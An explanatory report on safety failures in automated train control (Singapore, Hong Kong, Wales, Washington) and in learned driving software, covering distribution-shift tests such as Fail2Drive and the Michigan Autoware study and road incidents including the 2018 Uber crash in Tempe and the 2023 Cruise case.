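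The minister called the root cause a "software logic issue". The requirements had no rule for points that never stop moving, and the configuration of the line exposed this error. Tests after the collision showed that CBTC in active mode would have carried the zone across the points correctly. If the two parts had still been separate, CBTC would also have put a new zone around the train when it reached Pioneer. Engineers used passive mode to find faults in the new system before it controlled any trains. Once they connected it to the active part, a mistake in passive mode could affect trains that CBTC was driving.

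Testing missed the fault because the conditions had to occur in an order that Thales hadn't anticipated. Thales corrected the circuit at the points the next day and promised to change the software so that the zone would cross points regardless of their status. It also set up a simulator in Singapore, where the LTA and the operator, SMRT, have been able to test software under local conditions since April 2018. The LTA closed the link between the two signalling systems and didn't restore weekday trains across it until 28 May 2018.

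### Tsuen Wan line, Hong Kong, 2019

The Hong Kong collision happened at 2:44 a.m. on 18 March 2019, when the line was closed to passengers. The operator, MTR, was testing a new CBTC system from a joint venture of Alstom and Thales. Staff were using 34 trains to rehearse what they would do if two of the computers controlling the line failed. A train entering Central station at 19 km/h hit one leaving at 31 km/h over the same crossover, the track linking the two main lines. The collision damaged three cars of one train and derailed two sets of wheels on the other. Both drivers went to hospital and left the same day.

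*Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019), by Hong Kong's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD), traces the collision to the third of three computers. The first controlled the trains, and the second held identical data so that it could take over immediately. MTR had asked for the third so that the line could keep running if both failed. The suppliers' standard systems had never included a third computer.

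The designers of the third computer didn't have it copy everything from the other two, because it might also have copied whatever had made them fail. They left out six kinds of route data, including the data that prevents two trains from using a crossover at once. When the third computer took over, a subroutine, or short piece of program, was supposed to rebuild this data by combining current readings from trackside equipment with a stored list of the places where routes conflict. On the night of the exercise the subroutine didn't run. The crossover at Central was missing from the computer's list of conflicts, and ATP let both trains enter it.

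According to a Hong Kong Legislative Council paper, the contractor found in June 2017 that the program did not follow the original design. When it changed the code in July to correct this, it introduced the coding error.

The error went undetected through 20 months of checks, mainly because the documents were poor. Testers check a program against its written requirements. The design documents listed several kinds of data that the third computer would not copy, but omitted the data on conflicting routes, so testers had no written requirement to check that the computer rebuilt it. The contractor also didn't fully simulate conflicting routes after a failure of both main computers, either in the factory or on the line. A suitable test was possible, because simulators in Hong Kong and Toronto reproduced the collision afterwards with the same version of the software.

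MTR's independent safety assessor, the consultancy Arthur D. Little, also reported weaknesses in October 2018. It said in February 2019, and again 13 days before the collision, that an unsafe incident was unacceptably likely and that it was not convinced the system fully met international standards. MTR postponed the opening by six months but continued the exercises. The assessor's job was to judge whether the line was safe for passengers, not for tests. TPD System Asia, a consultancy that EMSD hired, found that people had misread a PowerPoint presentation as permission for the exercises.

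It's less clear that heeding the warnings would have uncovered this particular error, since they were about how the contractor developed software in general. EMSD thought that an independent audit of the code, due in February 2019 but unfinished, might have found the error, though its own consultants thought the audit might have missed it. Roderick Smith, a railway safety expert at Imperial College who also advised EMSD, noted that nobody had clearly told MTR to stop testing. But MTR could have stopped without anyone finding the error first, because the contractor's poor development process was reason enough to keep 34 trains from depending on its software.

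MTR's own investigation panel agreed about the cause but focused on the contractor. EMSD added that MTR should have relied less on the contractor, given the unusual design.

### Cambrian Coast line, Wales, 2017

The failure in Wales hurt nobody, but the investigation shows in unusual detail how a weakness can go undetected through every check. Since 2011 the Cambrian lines have used a pilot version of the European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS), which replaces signals beside the track with instructions on a screen in the cab. A person drives each train, and the system applies the brakes if the train goes too fast.

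*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes two computer systems that handled temporary speed restrictions. In October 2017 the line had seven of these restrictions, all meant to give people at level crossings enough time to see a train coming. The main computer sent instructions to trains, but restarting it erased the temporary restrictions from its memory. A second system stored its own copy, sent the restrictions to the main computer again after each restart, and displayed them to the signallers.

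Just after 11 p.m. on 19 October, a train requested a stretch of track that the main computer had already given to another train. The computer restarted, as its programmers had intended for any situation they had not foreseen. The second system failed to send the restrictions, but it still showed them all on its screen with green flags, meaning they were in force, and activated the button for resuming service. Signallers compared the screen with a printed list, found that the two matched, and pressed the button.

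Three trains ran over the line the next morning before anyone reported a problem. At about 10:02 a fourth passed through a 30 km/h restriction near Barmouth at about 80 km/h, giving anyone who relied on seeing it about 60% less warning than at 30 km/h. The driver then reported that his display was wrong. Technicians tried several restarts without success. Staff then deleted the stored data, typed in the restrictions by hand and sent a slow test train over the line to check them. Normal service resumed at 3:50 p.m.

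The design depended on the signallers' comparison. The main computer met safety integrity level 4, the strictest, but the second system met only level 2. The manufacturer, Ansaldo STS, compensated for the lower level by having a person check that the restrictions had arrived. That check is useful only if the screen gets its information independently of the upload, but the same part of the program handled both. When it failed, it stopped sending restrictions to the main computer and stopped updating the screen, which still showed the information from before the restart.

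An error message appeared on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally worked, and neither the staff's training nor the manual explained it. After a normal restart, the flags come back one at a time as the computer confirms each restriction. This time they all came back at once, which nobody had told signallers to watch for.

A corrupted database probably stopped the program. RAIB couldn't confirm this because the people restoring the service had deleted the database and let the computers overwrite the logs. The design was weak whatever the trigger. The programmers, who worked in Spain from specifications prepared by colleagues in France, probably didn't know that the upload and the display needed separate paths, because nobody had written it down. The validation test for the screen didn't cover this kind of failure.

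Repeated testing might well have missed the fault too. The main computer restarted itself 10 to 12 times a year, and more often in the early years, so it had probably restarted more than 60 times since 2011. If this was the first time the restrictions went missing, a tester who restarted the computer a few times would almost certainly have seen no fault.

The European specification allowed the trackside equipment about one dangerous random failure in a billion hours, or 114,000 years. Demonstrating that rate by testing would take about three billion hours without a failure, according to the formula for fleets without a death. Railway standards therefore rely on careful specification, independent review and analysis of possible failures to prevent design errors. This process failed at several points on the Cambrian lines.

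The safety case, the documented argument that the system was safe, drew on a similar system still in development for a French high-speed line. The independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, asked for evidence that the French system had been fully assessed, but accepted a review by the French railway SNCF that predated an important change. The French designers later moved temporary restrictions into permanent memory, so that a restart would no longer erase them. They did this so that track maintenance staff wouldn't have to check the restrictions after every restart, and didn't know they were also removing the weakness. Ansaldo STS decided that the Welsh line didn't need the change because signallers were already checking the screen.

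Network Rail, which owns the line, also reviewed the documents, but RAIB thinks it probably lacked the experience to do so rigorously. Some remedies took years. A letter from the Office of Rail and Road, *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2024), reports that two of RAIB's five recommendations were closed more than six years after the incident.

### What the drivers could notice

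The Welsh driver who reported the missing restrictions had already gone through one of them at 80 km/h. His report came too late to protect anyone at that crossing, but it kept the error from affecting later trains that day. He could recognise the error because he had information from outside the failed system. Drivers receive weekly notices of temporary restrictions, and this one had been in place since 2014.

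The three drivers before him had access to the same notices but reported nothing. RAIB suggests that staff rely so heavily on the speed shown in the cab that it may override what they remember. It made no recommendation about how drivers use the notices, because ERTMS is supposed to enforce the restrictions without relying on drivers to remember them.

The driver of the second train at Joo Koon had no comparable source of information. He had learned in training that a train under active CBTC would always have at least one protective zone, and the controllers believed the same. The first train's driver promptly reported a fault, but the symptom was a speed limit of 18 km/h, which didn't show that the train had lost its protection. The controllers responded sensibly to the problem they knew about, but their plan put an unprotected train in front of an automatic one.

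*Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* (2018) states that a driver who knew of the danger could have switched to manual driving or pressed the emergency stop button. The train's logs showed that the driver couldn't brake in time. A rough calculation suggests that he had to press the button within about seven seconds of the train starting to move, assuming that the train accelerated and braked at about 1 metre per second squared and that the brakes took a second to act. For the first few of those seconds, the train moved as an automatic train normally does when the track ahead clears.

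In Hong Kong, the driver of the train entering Central pressed the emergency button before the collision, but the train could not stop in time. TPD System Asia concluded that nobody could reasonably have expected the drivers or controllers to do more.

### An equipment failure at Fort Totten

The 2009 collision near Fort Totten on the Washington metro also involved an automatic train and a driver who braked too late, but it began with faulty hardware. A track circuit produced a stray signal that looked like the signal for empty track. On 17 June, five days before the collision, workers had replaced a component of the circuit and increased its transmitter power. According to official findings quoted in IEEE Spectrum, the circuit had been wrongly indicating clear track since then. The Washington Examiner's *Metro systems flop in crash* (2010) reports that a maintenance crew noticed the malfunction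 that day, but trains kept running. Drivers didn't report it because brief drops in permitted speed are a normal part of keeping trains apart.

On 22 June a train in heavy traffic lost its speed commands and stopped. According to the NTSB, its operator assumed the train ahead was the reason and waited for the commands to return. The train behind was in automatic mode, and its speed command fell to zero for 39 seconds before returning to 55 mph. The collision cut the power 48 seconds later. Investigators found the second train's emergency brake button pressed and its operator dead in the cab, one of the nine people killed. Another 52 people went to hospital.

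The control logic had worked as its designers intended. It received a signal that the track was empty and allowed the next train to proceed, and flawless software would have done the same. At Central, the readings from the track were available, but the software failed to use them.

Equipment and software also call for different kinds of prevention. Equipment can deteriorate, so technicians can catch signs of trouble by measuring it regularly. The metro had a circuit test that could have done this at Fort Totten, but didn't use it. Stored records showed the same kind of stray signal in a circuit near Rosslyn station as far back as 1988. Code doesn't wear out, so a technician could have inspected the third computer in Hong Kong every night for 20 months and found nothing broken. A spare computer protects against a broken part, but if it runs the same faulty program, it will produce the same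 error.

The incident at Joo Koon began with faulty equipment on a train, and the one in Wales probably began with corrupted data. Designers should expect both kinds of fault and write software that stays safe when they happen.

### Changeovers and missing records

In all three cases, the software failed to preserve safety information through a changeover. In Wales the main computer restarted, and in Hong Kong a backup computer took over. In Singapore the substitute zone disappeared at a set of points, and its loss became dangerous when the train switched signalling systems. In both Hong Kong and Singapore, CBTC had lost information about where it needed to keep trains apart. After the Hong Kong collision, the LTA said that, on preliminary information, its causes were "completely different" from those at Joo Koon. This is true of the immediate faults, which were a coding error in Hong Kong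 and, at Joo Koon, a gap in the requirements at the boundary between old and new signalling.

ATP normally stops a train when information is missing, but in these failures the missing information was about hazards. The Welsh computer had no record of a speed restriction, so it allowed trains to run at the normal line speed. The Hong Kong computer had no record of a conflict at Central, so it gave two trains permission to use the crossover. The software could not distinguish a place without a hazard from one whose hazard was missing from its records.

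Changeovers are dangerous because software has to copy, reload or rebuild those records during them. They are also rare, so engineers see them less often than normal running. The restart in Wales took about 20 minutes, so 12 like it would take up about four hours a year. If software failures began at random moments, very few would begin during a restart or a switch to a backup. Three investigations are too few to measure the extra risk, and investigators only study changeovers that went wrong. Still, changeovers very probably contributed to these failures.

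Some faults of this kind are found before they do harm. During a test run in Manchester in 2015, a signalling workstation had a software error but gave no alarm for it. Network Rail's *Manchester East Westcad System* (2016) says everything looked normal until someone spotted a problem with the test train's description on the screen. In 2020 MTR suspended the launch of new signalling on Hong Kong's East Rail line the day before it was due. The South China Morning Post reported that a fault could have sent a train along the previous train's route to the wrong station. *Rail signal system report reviewed* (2021) says investigators examined the software code and data logs and simulated the incident.

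A fault is easier to deal with when it keeps producing visible errors. The Washington metro's automatic trains overrun their platforms several times a day, so everyone knows about the problem. In Wales, the protection was missing for 11 hours while the screen showed it as working. Simon French, then Britain's chief inspector of rail accidents, said in a statement with RAIB's report that digital railways "need to detect when they have failed" and alert the people who need to know.

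RAIB identified two changes to the Welsh software, either of which would have prevented the incident. The software could have sent the restrictions and the signallers' display data along separate paths, or monitored whether the program that handled both was still working. Both techniques are common in safety engineering, but the designers had to recognise the weakness before they could apply them. A mathematical proof that the software met its specification wouldn't have revealed the weakness, because the specification didn't require separate paths.

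Staff at the Welsh control centre now restart the main computer a second time after every automatic restart. They then check that the restrictions have loaded and confirm this with a separate data logger. Maintenance staff also check every day that trains are receiving the restrictions. These checks depend on people doing the same dull task correctly for years, but unlike the old check, they don't rely on the screen alone.

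MTR had added the third computer to keep trains moving if both main computers failed. According to another Hong Kong Legislative Council paper, MTR and its contractor agreed not to use it when the new signalling enters service. A failure of both main computers will then cause more disruption than MTR had wanted, but the trains can be stopped without computer control.

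## Tests of learned driving software in unfamiliar situations

The train control programs in Singapore, Hong Kong and Wales failed in situations that their specifications had left out. Learned driving software has no complete specification for engineers to check for such gaps, so researchers test it in unfamiliar situations, mostly in simulation, and count how often it fails.

### Distribution shift and false confidence

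Let *x* be what a car's sensors record and *y* the right response. Training examples come from a probability distribution P_train(*x*, *y*), and the situations the car meets on the road come from another, P_use(*x*, *y*). Training adjusts the network *f* to reduce its average error on the first:

*R*_train(*f*) = average of error(*f*(*x*), *y*) over P_train

Safety depends on the software's average error over P_use, the distribution of situations it meets on the road. Under distribution shift, P_use differs from P_train, the distribution it was trained on, so a low training error doesn't guarantee a low error on the road. The shift may affect only the sensor data, as when snow hides the lane markings but the car should still drive in the same place. It may also change the right response, as when a car trained in America has to drive on the left.

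A network can also have a low average error rate but fail in a rare situation that its training data includes. If the situation makes up one training example in 100,000 and the network always gets it wrong, those errors add only 0.001 percentage points to its overall error rate.

A network can be wrong and still report high confidence. Suppose it sorts objects into cars, cyclists and pedestrians. It gives each class *k* a score *z*_k and converts the scores into probabilities:

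p_k = e^(*z*_k) ÷ Σ e^(*z*_j)

If a horse on the road produces scores of 6 for cyclist, 1 for pedestrian and 0 for car, the network reports a cyclist with 99% probability. The formula that turns scores into probabilities only compares the known classes with each other, so the result doesn't show whether any of them fits. Adding a class for "no object" creates a different danger, because the network may assign the horse to that class. *RailVQA* (2026) describes a railway example in which an object detector reported "no objects" in frame after frame while a bicycle lay across one of the rails.

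### How small errors build up

Software that learns by imitating human drivers can also compound its own errors. Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so the training data contain few views from anywhere else. If the software drifts slightly, it gets a view that is rare in its training data and is then more likely to make another error. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes this problem.

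An earlier analysis by Ross and Bagnell, which *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) summarises, puts a limit on the damage. Suppose a drive has *H* steps, the software departs from the expert's action with probability *ε* at each step, and each step off course costs at most 1. Up to a constant factor, the expected added cost is then no more than the smaller of *H* and *εH*². The square comes from the case in which the software never gets back on course. The probability that its first error comes at step *t* is *ε*(1 − *ε*)^(*t*−1), and it then spends the remaining *H* − *t* + 1 steps lost, so

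added cost = Σ *ε*(1 − *ε*)^(*t*−1) × (*H* − *t* + 1), for *t* from 1 to *H*

The table assumes ten decisions a second and one error in 10,000 decisions, with errors independent of each other until the car goes off course.

| Length of drive | Steps | Steps lost if the car never recovers | Steps lost if it recovers at once | *εH*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 20 seconds | 200 | 2.0 | 0.02 | 4 |
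| 100 seconds | 1,000 | 48 | 0.10 | 100 |

Doubling the drive from 10 to 20 seconds doubles the total error for a car that recovers from its mistakes and quadruples it for one that doesn't. Real cars correct most small errors, so the quadrupling is a worst case.

Developers can test a new release on recorded drives, but the recording shows what happened when a human drove, regardless of the software's output. Errors therefore can't build up in such an open-loop test. In a closed-loop test, the software's actions affect the sensor input it receives next, and *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that models with good open-loop results do worse in closed-loop tests.

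Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy, DAgger, lets the software drive, has an expert supply the right action for the situations it gets into, and retrains it on those examples. The expected number of mistakes then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the drive. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) applies a version of this to SimLingo, a driving model that came much closer to collisions in simulation than any of the driving in its training data.

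DAgger needs an expert who knows what to do, but Nebot and Berrio Perez point out that human drivers may respond inconsistently in unusual situations. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, in the worst case, consulting an expert during training gives no improvement over plain imitation.

### End-to-end models on altered routes

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) measured how unfamiliar situations affect seven learned driving models in CARLA, a closed-loop simulator. The researchers built 100 pairs of short routes, averaging 219 metres. Both routes in a pair have the same road and traffic, but one contains a standard CARLA situation and the other an altered version, such as an animal crossing in place of a pedestrian. Any difference in results should therefore come from the alteration. The table gives the share of routes each model completed successfully,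 averaged over three runs.

| Model | Input | Familiar routes | Altered routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39% | 31% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36% | 28% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52% | 46% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 71% | 57% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79% | 55% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 79% | 61% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions | 85% | 58% |

On average, the success rate fell by 22.8% of its original value. A hand-written program with full access to the simulator's data had success rates of 97% and 95%. The researchers had extended it to handle the new situations, so its results show only that the routes were drivable.

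PlanT 2.0 received the exact position of every object from the simulator, but its success rate still fell by almost a third, so better sensors alone would not have solved the problem. Its score for driving round roadworks fell from 100 to 0 when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign. TransFuser++, by contrast, fell to 0 without the sign. Both models had learned to react to particular objects that usually accompany roadworks instead of learning the general rule that a car can't drive through a blocked lane.

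The four strongest models did worst when they had to do something that was rare in training, such as waiting at a fully blocked road. All four drove into a wall that usually had a full-size picture of a road on it. TransFuser++ did so even though its lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, doesn't depend on what is printed on a surface. SimLingo hit people walking along its lane in 87% of runs. The models did much better when an unfamiliar object only required them to slow down, and they mostly ignored irrelevant objects beside the road.

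These are research models that learned from a limited set of simulated objects, and Gerstenecker and colleagues don't claim that the results carry over to real roads. Nor do the success rates show how dangerous a model would be in ordinary traffic. A crash rate also depends on how often each situation comes up:

crash rate = Σ (occurrences of situation *i* per mile) × (chance of a crash in situation *i*)

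*Fail2Drive* measures only the chance of failure in each situation, and few drivers will ever meet a wall with a road printed on it.

### The Michigan test of Autoware

In October 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, which describes two tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system popular with researchers.

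The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driving licence exam. It covers 14 skills in 783 simulated cases, each run three times. The researchers graded the cases by how hard the car would have to brake, accelerate or swerve to avoid a crash, compared with what human drivers do in recorded traffic, and left out cases that were trivial or impossible. One collision in any run meant failing that skill. Autoware passed six of the 14 skills, including following another car, obeying a traffic light and giving way to a pedestrian at a crosswalk.

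| Skill failed | Runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 99 | 79% |
| Oncoming car drifting into the lane | 153 | 71% |
| Another car turning left across its path | 297 | 56% |
| Another car entering a roundabout | 222 | 46% |
| Turning right | 111 | 32% |
| Entering a roundabout | 120 | 7% |
| Another car turning right in front of it | 216 | 2.8% |
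| Turning left across traffic | 273 | 2.6% |

The pass mark is strict, but a pass proves little about rare failures. Autoware passed the test in which other cars cut in, with no collisions in 108 runs. If the runs were independent, its true collision rate in that test could still be as high as 2.8%, which is more than the 2.6% in the left-turn test it failed.

For the Driving Intelligence Test, Autoware drove laps of a simulated town with random traffic. The researchers based the other drivers' behaviour on real data and checked that they crashed about as often as people do (2.93 times per million miles in the simulation, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records). Crashes that rare would take too long to observe, so the researchers made the other cars behave dangerously more often and corrected for this afterwards. If a sequence of events has probability *p* in normal traffic and *q* in the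 test, a crash in that sequence counts as *p* ÷ *q* of a crash. If a dangerous swerve is made 1,000 times more common, each crash it causes counts as a thousandth of a crash.

After about 3,500 laps, the estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate of 0.003. The correction is sound for events the simulator can produce, but it can't add events missing from the simulated traffic.

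The laps also exposed faults that fixed scenarios could easily miss. On one small roundabout, Autoware got stuck while replanning its path, but only when another car was in a particular position. Its developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it. Autoware also stopped at a green light for a car approaching from the side, because its prediction module did not account for the other car's red light.

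Autoware's crash rate is weak evidence about commercial fleets. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Autoware may not perform as well as Waymo's system, and the difference is probably very large. Autoware's rate is equivalent to 3,010 crashes per million miles, while IIHS counted 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo's driverless cars. The two figures are based on different definitions of a crash, but that can hardly explain a factor of more than 2,000. Autoware's figure may also be out of date, because it already appeared in a version of the study from the previous year, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025).

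The test is also a poor measure of learned perception, because Autoware received the true positions of all objects and never had to recognise anything with its sensors. The traffic-light fault came from a documented gap in the design, much like the missing requirements in train control software.

They also tested a commercial system, Tesla's Full Self-Driving 12.5.5, on a track with a dummy car and a dummy child. It passed all ten cases. These covered two skills on which Autoware had collided in 56% and 79% of simulated runs. Ten passes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

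### Methods for coping with the unfamiliar

A car could try to detect unfamiliar situations by measuring how far a scene lies from those in the training data, or by running several separately trained networks and checking whether they disagree. Setting the threshold for an alarm is difficult. Suppose that one minute of driving in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and that the alarm goes off in 95% of those minutes and in 1% of ordinary ones. The alarm would then go off about once every 100 minutes, and more than 99% of alarms would be false. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more unfamiliar situations.

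In the case of the bicycle on the rail, the system in *RailVQA* passed the images to a larger model that works with pictures and text, and that model identified the bicycle. However, the larger model's instructions warned that the detector often missed bicycles, rocks and debris, and told it to disregard the "no objects" report. The example doesn't show that the system could have discovered the problem without that warning.

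Other researchers let the network adapt while it drives. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that adaptation improved the driving scores of five models under heavy artificial sensor noise. But the test used only ten simulated routes, and for models with several configurations, the published score is the best one. A separate analysis found that adaptation made driving worse in some scenarios.

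Simulation can supply rare events in large numbers for training and testing, but only events that its designers thought of or that its traffic model can generate. Gerstenecker and colleagues accept that testing can never cover every rare situation.

Redundant sensors help if they fail for different reasons. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), on driverless freight trains, relies on this independence. If each of two channels misses one obstacle in 100, and their failures are independent, both miss the same obstacle one time in 10,000. But if both miss one obstacle in 500 because of fog, or because neither network was trained on anything like it, the combined miss rate is about 20 times as high. An extra sensor is also useless if the network doesn't use its data. TransFuser++ hit obstacles that were plainly visible in its lidar data.

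Hand-written rules can check learned software. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) tested a program that stored the locations of a railway's signals and stopped the train if the learned software didn't detect one at the expected place. This works because signals don't move, but it can't be done for pedestrians or fallen trees, whose positions no map can list. The results got worse when the researchers added another check, on whether each detection was correct. One danger was that this check might reject a correctly detected stop signal.

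As a last resort, a vehicle can stop when its software is uncertain. The models in *Fail2Drive* seldom stopped and usually kept following the lane. A more cautious model would avoid the wall but might block a junction for no reason, as Autoware did at the green light. Designers therefore have to measure unnecessary stops as well as collisions, because a vehicle that never moves would pass any test that counts only crashes.

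### Obstacle detection on main-line railways

Driverless metros can largely avoid unfamiliar situations by keeping people and objects off the track. Main lines have level crossings and long open stretches, so a driverless train there needs cameras or lidar, and learned software to interpret their data. European rules allow a developer to show that such a system is safe enough by comparing it with the human driver it replaces.

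*Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) collects what is known about train drivers' performance. In German field trials, drivers typically noticed a person on the track from 240 metres away by day and from less than 60 metres at night. A train braking at 1 metre per second squared needs nearly a kilometre to stop from 160 km/h. These distances help explain why, in accident data from one European region, drivers could avoid only about 28% of collisions in good visibility (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%) and 12% in all conditions. On those figures, removing the driver without a replacement would increase collisions by about 13% overall, or by 40% in good visibility.

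Tagiew and Balaji also published 711 reaction measurements from 43 drivers in simulators. The drivers knew that coloured cubes would appear and only had to sound the horn, which is easier than noticing a rare obstacle on an ordinary shift. The cleaned data leave out the cubes that drivers missed, so we can't use them to measure how often a driver fails to see something.

Learned detectors are still weak at the long distances that matter most. *Rail-BEV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines lidar with a forward camera and uses the position of the rails to help interpret the scene. The paper reports average precision, a score from 0 to 100% that rises when a detector finds more objects and falls when it makes false detections. For pedestrians more than 100 metres away, the system scored 36.8%, while two detectors designed for road vehicles scored 2.9% and 0.3%.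 The system scored only 7.5% overall on a stricter measure of whether it placed objects correctly in relation to the rails.

The test used 230 frames from five recorded sequences, mostly around stations and signals. Huang and colleagues make no claim about open main lines, night or bad weather. They found that using the rail corridor to correct the detections raised the average score but slightly lowered the scores for pedestrians and obstacles. These results don't show whether the system is better or worse than a driver, because average precision isn't a detection rate and no driver looked at the same scenes.

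German developers have made the task easier by limiting where and how fast their driverless train runs. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain SystemComponents* describes driverless trips to and from storage tracks, without passengers and at no more than 40 km/h. Boursorama's *En crise, le rail allemand veut se rajeunir à l'aide de l'IA* reports that the train detects hazards with lidar, ultrasound and infrared cameras and can brake by itself. At 40 km/h, it needs only about 60 metres to stop at the same braking rate. The European Train Control System provides its ATP, so the obstacle detector doesn't have to prevent collisions with other trains.

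## Road incidents and recalls of driverless cars

A simulator can repeat a scene hundreds of times, but someone must first think to build it. Incidents on public roads reveal situations that nobody simulated, and investigators can sometimes trace them to a particular part of the driving software. The car may misidentify an object (a perception error), misjudge where it will go (a prediction error), or respond wrongly (a planning error). The fault may also be a missing requirement, meaning that nobody specified what the car should do in that situation.

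Incident lists alone can't be used to calculate a rate, because they leave out the drives on which nothing went wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, while its crash rate per mile has been falling. Some incidents are also much more likely than others to be listed. For example, school buses in Austin, Texas, have cameras that film vehicles passing them illegally, but few roadworks have such cameras.

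Incidents can still show which situations cause trouble. Henry Liu, who worked on the Michigan tests of Autoware, estimates that about 95% of accidents and disengagements involving automated vehicles happen in situations that are routine for people. He was giving an impression rather than a count, in an interview for *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026).

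### Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's own experimental automated driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's records. The car was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane, and the woman was crossing from its left, away from any crosswalk.

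| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Nowhere, or along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
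| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected her in time and the software tracked her until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions. Working out an object's speed takes at least two positions:

speed = distance between positions ÷ time between them

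Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions. With only one position left, it treated her as stationary. If it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane for long enough to record new positions, it assumed she would travel along that lane. It did not predict that she would be in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

Uber's rules for emergencies then delayed the braking. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or for braking force to build up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second so that it could rule out a false alarm or the operator could take over. The operator got no alert when that second began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the car would only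 sound an alert and slow gently. Uber had not programmed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

Even without the pause, the limit on how fast braking could build up meant that the car would have needed 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach 7 metres per second squared, longer than it had left. The Volvo's brakes could slow it at about 9 metres per second squared on that road. If the car had braked that hard as soon as the software recognised the emergency, and the brakes had taken 0.2 seconds to act, it would have reached her at roughly 14 mph. It would also have arrived later, so she might have walked clear.

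Volvo's standard emergency braking might have done this, but Uber switched it off whenever its own system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three.

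The operator, who was the last safeguard, was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman, and braked only afterwards.

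The scene would probably not have been very difficult for an attentive driver. A bend in the road might have delayed the first sight of the woman, but the NTSB estimated that such a driver would still have had two to four seconds to notice her and respond. When police restaged the scene at the same time of night, an officer driving at only 5 mph could see a person at the roadside from 637 feet away.

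The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, so a database that lists one critical reason per crash would probably list human error. But the software's perception, prediction and planning had all failed before the operator looked up. Uber's design also lacked a requirement to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk, even though Uber trained its operators to expect them. The software could predict such a crossing only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

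The NTSB also criticised Uber's supervision of its operators. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut each car's crew from two people to one. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings, although it had already caught 18 of them breaking its phone rules.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, to allow for people crossing anywhere, and to brake at once in an emergency. None of these changes needed a new sensor. In Uber's own simulation, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. Before the crash, Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. None of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents Uber listed in automated mode involved a car hitting a pedestrian, so they gave little warning of this fault.

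### Pedestrians in San Francisco and Santa Monica

In the Cruise case, the main failure came after the collision. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who ended up beneath a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi's software misread the collision and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet to the kerb. She survived, and Zipper reports that she received a settlement of roughly $10 million.

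Pulling over is usually the better fallback, but it was the wrong plan here because the perception system had not located the pedestrian. A requirement to stay still after hitting someone, until it was clear that nobody was under the car, would have kept the car in place. Anyone might have found it hard to avoid the first contact, but the decision afterwards was easy. Zipper thinks a human driver would probably have stopped.

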